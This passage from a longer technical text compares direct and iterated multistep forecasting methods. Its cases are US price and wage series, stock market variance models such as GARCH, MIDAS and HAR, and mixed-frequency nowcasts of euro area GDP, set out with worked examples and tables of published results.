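The series for prices, wages and money are an exception to the general result. With four lags, their mean ratio is 0.96 at 3 months, 0.90 at 6, 0.87 at 12 and 0.90 at 24, so direct forecasts are clearly better. For the other 135 series, the mean ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.09. But when both methods use 12 lags, the ratios for prices, wages and money are 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.04, so direct forecasts are no longer better.

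To see what happened to it, compare every method with the same benchmark, the iterated forecast with four lags. These are the mean relative MSFEs at 12 months:

| Method | Prices, wages and money | Other series |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direct, 4 lags | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Iterated, 12 lags | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Direct, 12 lags | 0.79 | 1.06 |

For the price group, direct fitting lowers the error by 13%, and eight more lags lower it by 20%. Doing both lowers it by only 21%, so the two changes mostly correct the same problem. The other series don't have this problem, so for them each change only adds estimation error. An iterated model with lags chosen by AIC can use many lags for one series and few for another. Over all 170 series, no method had a lower mean error than this model at any horizon.

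Marcellino and colleagues trace the fault to a large moving-average term, which means that part of last month's shock enters this month's value directly. They estimated this term for the eight price and wage series that gained most from direct forecasting. Leaving out the autoregressive part of their model, the change in monthly inflation follows

change in inflation = e(t) − θe(t−1)

where e is the shock. Their estimates of θ range from 0.66 to 0.93. When θ is close to 1, most of each shock disappears again the next month, as the thermometer error did in the tank. A sale on clothing, for example, lowers inflation in one month and raises it in the next. The best forecast is then an average of inflation over many past months, with weights that shrink by the factor θ for each month further back. If θ is 0.93, the latest five monthly rates carry only 30% of the total weight, and the latest 13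 carry 61%. A model with four lags of the change in inflation uses exactly five rates, and one with 12 lags uses 13.

Iterating makes the shortage of lags worse, and the extreme case, θ = 1, shows why. In this case, monthly inflation is a fixed but unknown rate plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Given plenty of data, least squares with four lags forecasts next month's inflation as the plain average of the last five monthly rates. No other weighting of those five rates is better at any horizon, so the direct forecast of the price level a year ahead adds 12 times this average to the current level.

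The iterated model starts from the same average. For the second month, it drops the oldest rate and puts its own first forecast in the gap. That forecast is an average of the same five months, so the recent ones now count more than once. By the twelfth month the weights are close to 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and a single odd month at the end of the record has too much influence. The MSFE for the price level 12 months ahead includes 12 units of future noise, which no method can avoid:

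| Lags | Iterated MSFE | Direct MSFE | Direct / iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 25.2 | 23.1 | 0.91 |

Adding lags helps far more than changing the method. The direct forecast keeps a 9% advantage with 12 lags, but these figures leave out the error from estimating the coefficients. Marcellino and colleagues ran a version of their test in which all 35 series in the group had this form, with the model fitted to changes in inflation. Relative to the iterated forecast with four lags, the 12-month MSFE was 0.89 for the direct forecast with four lags and 0.77 for both methods with 12. Estimation error therefore seems to have eliminated the direct forecast's remaining advantage on real data.

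### More predictors and shorter records

If direct forecasts suffer mainly from estimation error, they should do worse in models with more coefficients. Marcellino and colleagues checked this with vector autoregressions (VARs), in which each of several series depends on the past of all of them. They drew 2,000 random pairs of series from different groups and forecast both members of each pair. At 24 months the mean ratio of direct to iterated MSFE was 1.09 with four lags and 1.16 with 12, compared with 1.05 and 1.10 for single series. For prices, wages and money, adding lags again helped more than switching to direct forecasts. At 12 months, the ratio of MSFE to that of the iterated four-lag VAR was 0.87 for the direct four-lag forecast and 0.79 for the iterated forecast with 12 lags.

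Pesaran and colleagues used the same 170 series but varied the amount of data, estimating each model on only the latest 10 or 20 years. With lags chosen by AIC and ten years of data, the average error of the direct forecasts was 8% higher than that of the iterated ones at 12 months and 21% higher at 24. With twenty years, the gaps shrank to about 4% and 9%, and there was almost no difference at 3 and 6 months. Because the series and the forecasting period stayed the same, this is good evidence that the direct forecasts did worse because of larger estimation error.

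The result reversed when BIC chose the lags. With twenty years of data, direct forecasts then had a lower average error than iterated ones at all four horizons, by about 6% at 24 months. The iterated BIC models did badly on prices, wages and money, where their forecasts were persistently too high or too low. A forecaster who insists on models with few lags therefore has a reason to fit them directly, even to forecast two years ahead.

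Pesaran and colleagues also added factors as predictors. A factor is a weighted average that captures the common movement of many series, and they extracted one from each of the five groups. Iterated models with factors improved on single-series models for output, employment, construction and financial variables, but they did badly for prices, wages and money. With twenty years of data, the squared bias of the iterated factor forecasts at 24 months was 1.24 times the MSFE of the benchmark, an iterated single-series model estimated on ten years. The ratio for direct factor forecasts was 0.25. The factor models could use at most two lags, while the single-series models could use 12, so their poor results look like another case of too few lags.

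Direct forecasts can also have an advantage when some predictors matter only at longer horizons. Pesaran and colleagues simulated a target that follows one factor, which follows a second, which follows a third. The third factor does little to predict the target's next value but helps to predict it several months ahead. A forecaster who selects predictors by their one-step performance is likely to leave it out, whereas a direct regression for a later month can include it. Yet direct forecasts beat the best iterated ones in only a few of these simulations, and they conclude that misspecification has to be "quite large" before direct forecasts are more accurate.

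Bayesian estimation is another way to reduce the error that comes from estimating a model with many lags. A Bayesian VAR pulls its coefficients towards values set in advance by the forecaster, known as a prior, which makes it less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. Sugita (2022), in *Forecasting with Bayesian vector autoregressive models*, compared iterated and direct forecasts under three priors. In the simulations, iterated forecasts tended to be more accurate, especially with more lags and at longer horizons. The best results generally came from iterating a model whose prior pushes unimportant coefficients towards zero. That makes sense if long lags correct misspecification and their main drawback is the number of coefficients. But the study uses US data only as an illustration, so it adds little evidence about how misspecified real one-step models are.

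### The results after 2002

The strongest challenge to the 2006 findings comes from later data. *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts* (McCracken and McGillicuddy, 2018; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2019) mainly studies forecasts that depend on an assumed future. A central bank might want to know where inflation will go if interest rates follow a particular path, and bank stress tests use similar forecasts. The iterated method first makes an ordinary VAR forecast, then adjusts it according to how far the assumed path departs from the VAR's own forecast of interest rates. The direct method adds the values on the assumed path to the regression as extra predictors. To score the forecasts, McCracken and McGillicuddy used the path that the conditioning variable actually took as the assumed path.

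They first repeated the ordinary two-variable comparison of Marcellino and colleagues with 121 series from a newer database, and got almost the same figures. Then they moved the forecasting period forward. The table shows the mean ratio of direct to iterated MSFE for conditional forecasts of prices, wages and money, using pairs of series and 12 lags.

| Data used for estimation | Forecast period | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
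|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1959 | 1979–2002 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| From 1959 | 2003–2016 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| From 1984 | 2003–2016 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In the later period, using 12 lags no longer removes the advantage of direct forecasts. For pairs without any price, wage or money series, the 24-month figure also fell, but by less, from 1.18 in the first of these samples to 1.06 in the last.

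The change also appears in ordinary, unconditional forecasts. In slides with the same title, McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017) report these for 150 systems, each with one real, one nominal and one financial variable. For the nominal variables, which are consumer and producer prices, oil prices and hourly earnings, the 24-month ratio with 12 lags fell from 0.98 in the first sample to 0.52 in the last. Direct forecasts nearly halved the error in the last sample, but they were significantly better in only 13% of these comparisons, at the 5% level. Fourteen years contain only seven separate two-year periods, so a few episodes could produce a large difference.

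The years from 1984 belong to the Great Moderation, a period of steadier growth and inflation, and McCracken and McGillicuddy suspect that this steadiness contributed to the change. Leaving out the recession of 2007 to 2009 did not alter the pattern. Marcellino and colleagues had suggested that direct forecasts would improve as the sample grew, and they saw a slight improvement in the second half of their forecasting period. But more data cannot explain the change here, because a model estimated from 1984 has only about 19 years of data for its first forecast at the end of 2002, roughly as many as the models of 1979 had.

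McCracken and McGillicuddy looked for the mechanism, but the results were puzzling. Direct forecasts should gain when the VARs are more misspecified, yet tests for misspecification rejected the VARs less often in the Great Moderation than before. They then compared how each model's fit had changed between the two periods. For nominal variables at 24 months, the direct model had gained on the VAR in about 70% of cases. They suggest that simple direct models perform better when there is little to predict, but a comparison of in-sample fit supports this only indirectly. The moving-average term may also contribute, because inflation that stays near a steady rate resembles the θ = 1 example, where direct forecasts kept an advantage even with 12 lags. But that advantage was much too small to produce a ratio of 0.52.

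### Structural breaks

All these ratios are averages over many years, so they do not show which method is better just after a structural break, meaning a lasting change in how a series behaves. Marcellino and colleagues also dropped observations far outside a series' usual range, which removes some of the most volatile months. Their simulated series have fixed coefficients. Neither their data nor McCracken and McGillicuddy's extend to the 2020 pandemic.

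Chevillon and Hendry (2005), in *Non-parametric direct multi-step estimation for forecasting economic processes*, argue that direct estimation can be more accurate for series without a fixed mean when the one-step model ignores either regime shifts or errors that tend to reverse themselves. The second condition describes the price series with large moving-average terms, for which Marcellino and colleagues find direct forecasts more accurate as long as the models are short. Their data provide no comparable test of the first condition.

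A small model from McCracken and McGillicuddy shows that the direction of a break can matter as much as its size. Suppose inflation equals b times last month's interest rate plus a shock, and the interest rate equals 80% of last month's rate plus its own shock, with both variables measured from their means. Both shocks have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The forecaster knows next month's interest rate and wants to forecast next month's inflation. The VAR uses both this month's and next month's interest rates, while the direct regression uses only next month's. Both models are estimated on data from a long period in which b was 1. The numbers are invented.

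| Value of b in the forecast month | VAR MSFE | Direct MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no break) | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.75 | 1.39 |
| 1.6 | 1.75 | 2.83 |

Without a break, the direct forecast is worse because it leaves out useful information. If b falls to 0.4, the VAR loses more accuracy because it relies more on the old relationship. If b rises by the same amount, the direct forecast is again much worse. The example covers only one month ahead, so it shows the effect of a simpler model rather than the effect of the horizon.

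## Stock market variance, from one day to one quarter ahead

With economic series, iterated forecasts did worst when the one-step model had too few lags. Using too few lags is a greater risk with stock market variance, which can stay high for much of the year after a turbulent month. Forecasters can't observe variance directly, so they have to estimate it from returns. Banks and investors need variance forecasts over weeks or months to set risk limits, price options and decide how much to hold in shares.

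### Realised variance

A stock's return is the percentage change in its price. The variance of the return is its expected squared distance from its mean, and volatility is the square root of the variance. The mean daily return is tiny compared with ordinary daily movements, so the expected squared daily return is almost the same as the variance. If returns on different days are uncorrelated, the variance over the next k days is the sum of the k daily variances.

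Realised variance is the sum of the squared returns within a period. Suppose a stock index moves by 1, −2, 0.5, −0.5 and 1 percent over five days. The squares are 1, 4, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the realised variance for the week is 6.5 (in squared percent). The index ends the week where it began, so the squared weekly return is zero and misses the movement within the week.

Realised variance, the sum of squared daily returns, measures variance more precisely than the squared return over the whole period, and the difference grows with the length of the period. If daily returns are normal with a variance of 1, realised variance over 60 days has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 11. The squared 60-day return has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 85. Using returns within the day also improves precision. A US trading day has 78 five-minute intervals, and under the same assumptions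 the sum of their squared returns measures the day's variance with a standard error of about 16%, compared with 141% for the squared daily return.

### GARCH and its iterated forecast

GARCH stands for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, where the last word means that the variance changes over time. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), has one lag of the squared return and one of the variance:

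σ²(t+1) = ω + αr(t)² + βσ²(t)

Here r(t) is today's return, measured from its mean, and σ²(t) is the variance that the model gave for today. A large movement in either direction raises tomorrow's variance, and β controls how much of the previous variance carries over. The forecaster usually estimates ω, α and β by quasi-maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the sum of

ln σ²(t) + r(t)²/σ²(t)

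as small as possible over the historical record. The first term penalizes variances that are too high and the second penalizes variances that are too low.

A forecast for the day after tomorrow needs tomorrow's squared return, which is still unknown. Its expected value is tomorrow's variance, so the forecaster can put that in its place:

σ̂²(t+h) = ω + (α + β)σ̂²(t+h−1)

Because the squared return enters the equation linearly, this substitution does not cause the plug-in bias of nonlinear models. With m = ω/(1 − α − β) for the long-run mean, the forecast is

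σ̂²(t+h) = m + (α + β)^(h−1) × (σ²(t+1) − m)

The gap between the current variance and its mean therefore shrinks by the same proportion every day. To forecast the variance over k days, the forecaster adds up the k daily forecasts. A cruder but common method multiplies the one-day forecast by k, which assumes that the variance will stay at that level.

In this example, ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, so the long-run mean is 1, and the forecast for tomorrow is 3.

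| Days ahead, k | Iterated GARCH | One-day forecast × k | Long-run mean × k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.6 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 53.2 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | 130.2 | 180 | 60 |

Substituting the GARCH(1,1) equation into itself gives the latest squared return a weight of α, the one before it αβ, the one before that αβ², and so on. Iterating multiplies all these weights by the same number, so their proportions stay the same. With β = 0.9, a squared return from 20 days earlier has 12% of the weight of the latest one, whether the forecast is for tomorrow or for the next quarter. If some disturbances fade quickly and others last, recent returns should matter relatively less for a distant forecast, but GARCH(1,1) cannot make that adjustment.

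### The MIDAS regression

A MIDAS regression can change the proportions with the horizon. Its target is the realised variance over the next k days, and its inputs are the daily squared returns up to today:

RV over the next k days = μ + φ × [b₀r(t)² + b₁r(t−1)² + b₂r(t−2)² + …] + error

The weights b add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of past squared returns. The forecast for k days is this average multiplied by the slope φ, plus the intercept μ, which moves the forecast towards the mean. The forecaster estimates μ, φ and the weights separately for each k.

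Estimating every weight freely works badly. When Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004) tried it in *Predicting Volatility* with only ten daily lags, the coefficients varied erratically from one lag to the next. A MIDAS regression therefore makes the weights follow a curve with one or two parameters, written θ. In the formulas below, j counts days back from today, starting at 0, and J is the number of days the regression uses. Dividing each value on the curve by their total makes the weights add up to 1.

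| Curve | Weight before dividing by the total |
|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²) |
| Beta | z^(θ₁−1) × (1 − z)^(θ₂−1), where z = j/J |
| Hyperbolic | 1 for today, then the previous weight × (j − 1 + θ)/j |
| Step | One constant for recent days, lower constants for older blocks |
| Equal | 1 for every day |

The exponential curve with θ₂ = 0 declines geometrically, as the GARCH weights do. A negative θ₂ makes the weights of distant days fall faster. The beta curve can be flat, falling or hump-shaped. When θ₁ is 1, it is flat for θ₂ = 1 and falls steadily for θ₂ above 1. The hyperbolic curve drops sharply at first and then levels off, so it can give a large weight to yesterday and still give some weight to days from last quarter.

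With θ = 0.4 and only five days, the hyperbolic curve starts at 1, and its next values are 1 × 0.4/1 = 0.4, 0.4 × 1.4/2 = 0.28, 0.28 × 2.4/3 = 0.224 and 0.224 × 3.4/4 = 0.190. Dividing each value by their total, 2.094, gives weights of 0.48, 0.19, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09. The squares of the five returns in the earlier example, latest first, are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 4 and 1, and their weighted average is 1.08. If μ = 2 and φ = 3, the forecast for the next five days is 2 + 3 × 1.08 = 5.2. Equal weights would give 5.9, because they put more weight on the 2% fall.

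With 120 days of data, the curves differ mainly in how much weight they give the distant past. This table uses invented parameters: a geometric decline of 10% a day, a beta curve with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 5, the hyperbolic curve with θ = 0.4, and a step curve that gives each of the latest 20 days four times the weight of each earlier day.

| Curve | Latest 5 days | Days 6–20 | Days 21–60 | Days 61–120 |
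|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0% |
| Beta | 19% | 41% | 37% | 3% |
| Hyperbolic | 27% | 21% | 27% | 24% |
| Step | 11% | 33% | 22% | 33% |
| Equal | 4% | 13% | 33% | 50% |

Fitting the regression requires a numerical search over θ. Each trial value of θ fixes the weights, so the bracket becomes a single predictor and a simple regression gives μ and φ. The computer tries different values until it finds the best fit. In their 2009 study, Ghysels and colleagues used quasi-maximum likelihood, which is the same as least squares if the error variance is constant.

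### Results for US stocks since 1963

The 2009 comparison used daily returns on the whole US market from July 1963. Ghysels and colleagues first estimated each model on 1,000 days of returns, then re-estimated it as they moved forward through the data. The table gives each method's MSFE divided by that of the scaled-up one-day forecast. "Direct" here means a GARCH model fitted to k-day returns, unlike the direct forecasts of economic series, which use regressions.

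| Method | 5 days | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated daily GARCH | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.907 | 0.991 |
| Direct, GARCH on k-day returns | 0.868 | 0.989 | 1.076 | 1.307 |
| MIDAS, hyperbolic weights | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.769 |

Iterated forecasts are best at a horizon of one week. MIDAS is best by a small margin at ten days and by a large one at 30 days, while the direct GARCH forecast does worse than even the crude scaling rule.

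In the results reported by Ghysels and colleagues, the MSFE of MIDAS at 30 days is 16% below that of the next best method, iterated GARCH. At 60 days it is 19% below that of the next best method, which they label "integrated" and do not define, and 22% below that of iterated GARCH. Their text overstates the gain over the next best forecast as more than 20% at both horizons.

The scaled-up benchmark is weak. At one day, scaling means multiplying by 1, so the scaled forecast would equal the GARCH forecast if both used the same model. Its MSFE is 9% higher, so it must start from a poorer estimate of the one-day variance. Beating it at 60 days is also weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that variance is forecastable a quarter ahead, because the long-run mean might beat it too. The comparison of MIDAS with iterated GARCH does not depend on this benchmark.

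The reported errors also look too large. With returns written as decimals, the daily variance of the US market in this period was around 0.0001. The one-day MSFE for GARCH is 0.000049, and its square root, 0.007, is 70 times that variance. Even the crash of October 1987 is far too small to produce such an average. The paper's formula for the MSFE averages the errors without squaring them, so the figures may be mean absolute errors, or they may be in other units. Different units would not change the ratios, but absolute errors give crashes much less weight than squared errors do, so the methods could rank differently under squared errors.

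If the figures are squared errors in some other unit, they understate the differences between methods. The target is realised variance from daily returns, a noisy measure of the true variance. This noise adds the same amount to every method's MSFE, which moves all the ratios closer to 1.

Ghysels and colleagues also forecast the variance of five portfolios grouped by company size and five grouped by book-to-market ratio (a company's accounting value relative to its market price). MIDAS gains less for these portfolios. At 60 days, its MSFE is between 2% and 12% lower than that of iterated GARCH for the size portfolios, with the largest gain for the largest companies. It is 6% to 14% lower for four of the book-to-market portfolios and 2% higher for the other. The MIDAS rows for the first two book-to-market portfolios appear to be swapped, since each has the error level expected of the other.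 Swapping them back would give gains of about 2% and 11%.

For the smallest companies, the direct GARCH forecast at 60 days has 4.4 times the MSFE of the iterated one, compared with 1.2 times for the largest. Part of this gap probably arises because the direct model estimates the variance of the 60-day return, while the forecasts are scored against the sum of squared daily returns. Many small shares trade rarely, so news reaches their prices over several days and the portfolio's daily returns are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring days and fades geometrically, the variance of a 60-day return is about 1.5 times the sum of the daily variances.

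### Separating the method from the model

MIDAS beat iterated GARCH in this study, but the two differ in their weights as well as in whether they iterate. Ghysels and colleagues tried the other weighting curves too. These are their MSFEs relative to iterated GARCH, again for the whole market:

| MIDAS weights | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1.108 | 0.985 | 0.919 | 0.837 | 0.777 |
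| Beta | 1.156 | 1.006 | 0.937 | 0.842 | 0.808 |
| Step, changing after 20 days | 1.017 | 0.934 | 0.888 | 0.834 | 0.800 |
| Equal | 1.120 | 1.040 | 0.984 | 0.902 | 0.830 |
| Exponential | 1.304 | 1.201 | 1.148 | 1.075 | 0.997 |

Equal weights beat iterated GARCH from 15 days onwards, although they count yesterday no more than a day months ago. So most of the gain at long horizons does not require a carefully shaped weight curve. The exponential regression, which can reproduce GARCH's geometric weights, forecasts worse than iterated GARCH at every horizon up to 30 days and only matches it at 60, so fitting a model to the horizon is not enough to beat iteration.

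The exponential result is hard to interpret beyond that. The curve is almost flat when both parameters are close to zero, so it could have nearly matched the equal-weights forecast. Its much larger errors mean that either the estimation chose weights that fitted the past but failed later, or the numerical search stopped at a poor solution.

GARCH(1,1) may be a bad model to iterate over a quarter because it has only one decay rate. Suppose tomorrow's variance is 2 above its mean, and half of this excess fades by 10% a day and the other half by 0.5% a day. After 60 days, the variance is still 0.74 above its mean, nearly all of it from the slow half. A model with a single rate that matches the first day's decline would put it only 0.08 above. The water tank had the same problem, but there measurement noise made the one-step decay look too fast. A component GARCH model has two parts with separate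 rates, so it can be iterated without this problem.

Sheppard (2015), in *Comparing volatility models at multiple horizons*, an unfinished conference draft, tests this on 25 series of returns on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, some starting in 1926. The models include the component GARCH and Corsi's heterogeneous autoregression (HAR), which predicts variance from its averages over the last day, week and month (22 trading days). HAR's weights on individual days form a step curve. One version of HAR adds a 66-day average. Sheppard also uses the MIDAS weighting curves, but in an equation for the next day's variance that can be iterated forward like GARCH, so the same curve can supply both an iterated and a direct forecast.

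Sheppard's direct forecasts keep the daily returns as inputs and choose the parameters to fit the total variance over the next h days, which makes them direct in the economists' sense. The aggregated GARCH from the 2009 study is a separate model in the comparison, and it does badly here too. Replacing the squared h-day return in that model with realised variance raises its fit at 22 days from far below the median model's to about the median, so noise in the squared return causes most of the poor fit. The improved version still forecasts worse than most of its rivals.

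The scores use the QLIKE loss, which for a variance forecast F is

QLIKE = RV/F − ln(RV/F) − 1

The QLIKE loss is zero for a perfect forecast and penalizes forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. A forecast of half the realised variance has a loss of 0.31, and a forecast of double has a loss of 0.19. Extreme days affect QLIKE less than they affect the MSFE.

Among the iterated models, the component GARCH and the hyperbolic and beta curves with 66 lags did best. At 22 days, the component GARCH was significantly more accurate than GARCH(1,1) for 44% of the series and never significantly less accurate. The exponential curve was again poor, and was significantly less accurate than GARCH(1,1) for 80% of the series.

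Whether iterated or direct forecasts did better depended first on how Sheppard measured the variance used to fit the direct models. With squared h-day returns, the direct forecasts were never significantly better, and the iterated ones were better for at least 76% of the series for every model and horizon. With realised variance, the results were closer and depended on the model's memory and the amount of data. The table gives the share of series for which each method was significantly better at 22 days, with the iterated share first.

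| Model | 5 years of data | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH(1,1) | 24% / 0% | 4% / 16% | 0% / 28% |
| Component GARCH | 60% / 0% | 36% / 0% | 4% / 16% |
| HAR, 22 days | 12% / 8% | 8% / 24% | 4% / 72% |
| HAR, 66 days | 68% / 0% | 44% / 0% | 16% / 12% |
| Hyperbolic, 22 days | 32% / 12% | 8% / 32% | 4% / 84% |
| Hyperbolic, 66 days | 64% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 24% / 4% |

Direct forecasts are more accurate when the model predicts from only the past 22 days and is estimated on 20 years of data. Using the past 66 days instead removes their advantage, much as using 12 lags did for American prices up to 2002. With five years of data, the iterated forecasts are at least as good for every model in the table. A longer estimation window leaves fewer years to forecast, so the three columns cover different forecast periods, which may explain some of the change from left to right. The 25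 series are also not independent, since 15 are portfolios of US shares.

These results explain much of the 2009 ranking. The aggregated GARCH used noisy inputs, and MIDAS beat a one-day model in which shocks to variance faded at a single rate. But Sheppard's horizons stop at 22 days, and the largest MIDAS gains came at 60. The 2009 study did not include a component GARCH iterated for 60 days, which would be a fairer comparison for a MIDAS regression.

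### Variance measured from returns within the day

*Direct Versus Iterated Multiperiod Volatility Forecasts* (Ghysels, Plazzi and colleagues, 2019) used five-minute data to compare methods on 30 equity, Treasury, currency and commodity series from 2005 to 2018, at horizons of 5, 10, 22, 44 and 66 days. Iterated forecasts were better than direct ones within the GARCH family but worse among models of realised variance. MIDAS regressions were the most accurate both in and out of sample.

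The split makes sense if the direct GARCH models again used k-day returns, because direct regressions on realised variance keep the daily information. Realised variance is also much less noisy than squared daily returns, so estimating a separate regression for each horizon loses less accuracy. The MIDAS result extends the 2009 finding to more assets, a later period and competing models that use intraday returns. It does not show that iteration always fails at long horizons, because the result also depends on the memory of the models that Ghysels and colleagues iterated.

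More frequent data can be summarised before they enter the regression. In their 2004 paper, Ghysels and colleagues forecast the variance of the Dow Jones index and six individual stocks from one week to one month ahead, using five different daily measures as inputs. Realised power, the sum of the absolute five-minute returns within a day, was the best predictor. It gives less weight to extreme movements than the sum of squared returns. Putting the five-minute returns straight into the MIDAS regression was no better than using these daily summaries. Lags beyond about 50 days neither improved nor worsened the forecasts. This fits Sheppard's finding that 22 days are too few, but it does not show how many days a forecast for a full quarter needs.

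An older study, *Information Content of Volatility Forecasts at Medium-term Horizons*, covers a Toronto stock index and the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the yen, up to 30 trading days ahead. Regressions on past realised volatility did better than GARCH for roughly the first 10 to 15 days, after which there was little difference. In the 2009 study, by contrast, GARCH did better at short horizons and the regressions did better later. The regressions in the older study may have led early on because they had better inputs, since a precise measure of volatility over the last few days is most useful for forecasting the next few. The older study also found that forecasts still had some value at 30 days when compared with the sample variance, which is better evidence of forecastability than beating the scaling rule.

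### Recent comparisons

HAR is now the usual benchmark for realised volatility, and forecasters use it both ways. Zhao and Qiao (2026), in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, fit a separate HAR regression for each horizon:

ŷ(t+h) = b₀ + b₁ × latest day + b₂ × 5-day average + b₃ × 22-day average

All four coefficients depend on h. HAR's lag weights form a step curve, so this is close to a MIDAS regression with step weights, except that the target is volatility on a single day. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, instead iterates the basic HAR, citing Marcellino and colleagues' results for economic series.

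In *Time-Varying Factor-Augmented Models for Volatility Forecasting* (2025), MIDAS regressions forecast only slightly better than HAR one day ahead but much better seven days ahead. This matches the earlier pattern, in which MIDAS improved relative to its rivals as the horizon grew.

Brini forecasts the volatility of 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. All the econometric models use the latest 1,000 days. The benchmark is Log-HAR, an iterated HAR for the logarithm of volatility. The table shows average QLIKE loss divided by that of Log-HAR. It includes three of the nine pretrained neural networks in the study. These networks learned from large collections of other time series, and Brini uses them without further training.

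| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated HAR, fitted to volatility | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Direct HAR, fitted to variance | 1.187 | 1.137 | 1.049 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |

The direct HAR trails the iterated one by 19% at one day and is slightly ahead by 22 days. The direct method may not be the reason for this improvement, because the two models also differ in what they forecast. At one day there is nothing to iterate, so the gap must come from other differences, mainly that the direct model is fitted to variance and the iterated one to volatility. This difference can also help the direct model at longer horizons. Brini squares the volatility forecast to score it with QLIKE, and the result is too low on average, like the plug-in forecast of a nonlinear model. The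 shortfall equals the variance of the forecast error, which tends to grow with the horizon, and QLIKE penalizes low forecasts most. A clean test would fit the same HAR to the same quantity with both methods.

Taking logarithms made a larger difference. At 22 days, Log-HAR had a 19% lower mean squared error than the ordinary iterated HAR across the 50 assets. Logarithms reduce the influence of extreme days on the estimates, and an iterated model reuses those estimates at every step.

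Neural networks could do better than HAR at long horizons, because they can learn dependence that fades more slowly than HAR's 22-day memory allows. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (journal version 2023) found the largest gains over HAR a month ahead and attributed them to forecasts that stay closer to the long memory of the data. Most of Brini's pretrained networks, however, lost ground to Log-HAR as the horizon lengthened. Only Tiny Time Mixers, which has fewer than a million parameters, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and its advantage was under 2%.

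The gains were also small for a network trained on the volatility data themselves. Zhao and Qiao's network uses information from other countries' markets to make a limited correction to the direct HAR forecast. Across eight share indices from 2013 to 2026, it lowered the mean squared error by 1.7% at one day ahead and 1.1% at 22 days, and made little difference at five. The results of a rival network, which feeds its forecasts for the intermediate days back into itself, varied much more between training runs. Iteration cannot be the only cause, because the rival's results also varied much more at one day ahead, where there is no feedback.

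How well these networks rank can depend on the loss function. At 22 days, TimesFM 2.5 had a 15% higher QLIKE loss than Log-HAR on the average asset, but its mean squared error over all 50 assets was 5% lower. TimesFM's variance forecasts were lower on average, and QLIKE, unlike mean squared error, penalizes low forecasts more than high ones. When Brini rescaled every model's forecasts to correct their average level, Tiny Time Mixers lost its advantage at one and five days but remained the most accurate model at 22.

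## Euro area growth: mixed-frequency regression against an iterated mixed-frequency model

Mixed-frequency regressions do best at the shortest horizons when forecasting economic growth in the euro area, whereas they did best at the longest horizons for stock market variance. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is published once a quarter and with a delay. Monthly figures such as business surveys, industrial production and interest rates arrive sooner. In early December, a forecaster has only just received GDP for July to September but already has survey results for October and November. Economists call a forecast of the current quarter a nowcast.

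A MIDAS regression links quarterly GDP growth directly to monthly data. The iterated alternative is the mixed-frequency vector autoregression (VAR), which runs at monthly frequency and treats GDP as an unobserved monthly series. Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher compared the two on euro area data in *MIDAS versus mixed-frequency VAR* (2009). The figures below are from that paper, not the later journal version, *MIDAS vs. mixed-frequency VAR* (2011).

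### How the monthly model works

The VAR has two variables, monthly GDP growth g and one monthly indicator. Quarterly growth compares average output over three months with average output over the previous three, so it depends on monthly growth in five months. For the fourth quarter,

growth(Q4) = 1/3 g(Dec) + 2/3 g(Nov) + g(Oct) + 2/3 g(Sep) + 1/3 g(Aug)

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity, estimates g. It uses the VAR to predict the next month, then corrects the estimates by a fraction of the difference between the published figures and the prediction. The fraction is larger when the estimates are more uncertain. If a figure is not out yet, the filter skips that correction, so it can handle series that end at different dates. The related Kalman smoother also revises the estimates for earlier months.

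Suppose that the estimate of g is 0.10% for every month from May to September. The formula implies third-quarter growth of 0.30%, but the official figure, published in early December, is 0.50%. If the five estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the correction spreads the missing 0.20 percentage points in proportion to the five weights. It adds 0.095 points to July, 0.063 to June and August, and 0.032 to May and September. The revised estimates imply growth of exactly 0.50%.

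To forecast the fourth quarter, the forecaster runs the VAR forward. Let s be a business survey measured from its average, with readings of 0 in September, 5 in October and 10 in November, and take these invented equations:

g(next month) = 0.10 + 0.01 × s(this month)

s(next month) = 0.8 × s(this month)

The equations give growth of 0.10% in October, 0.15% in November and 0.20% in December. Together with the revised figures for August and September, this makes 0.41% for the quarter. For the first quarter of the next year, the survey forecast has to go back into the equations. It falls to 8 in December, 6.4 in January and 5.1 in February, and growth for the quarter is 0.52%. Growth is 0.43% in the following quarter and then approaches the long-run rate of 0.30%.

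The MIDAS regression goes straight to the quarter:

growth(Q4) = 0.15 + 0.3 × growth(Q3) + 0.02 × weighted average of s

If the weights halve with each month back, November gets 4/7, October 2/7 and September 1/7. The weighted average is then 7.14 and the growth forecast is 0.44%. Forecasting growth in the next quarter requires another regression. So does making the forecast a month earlier, because neither third-quarter GDP nor the November survey is available in early November.

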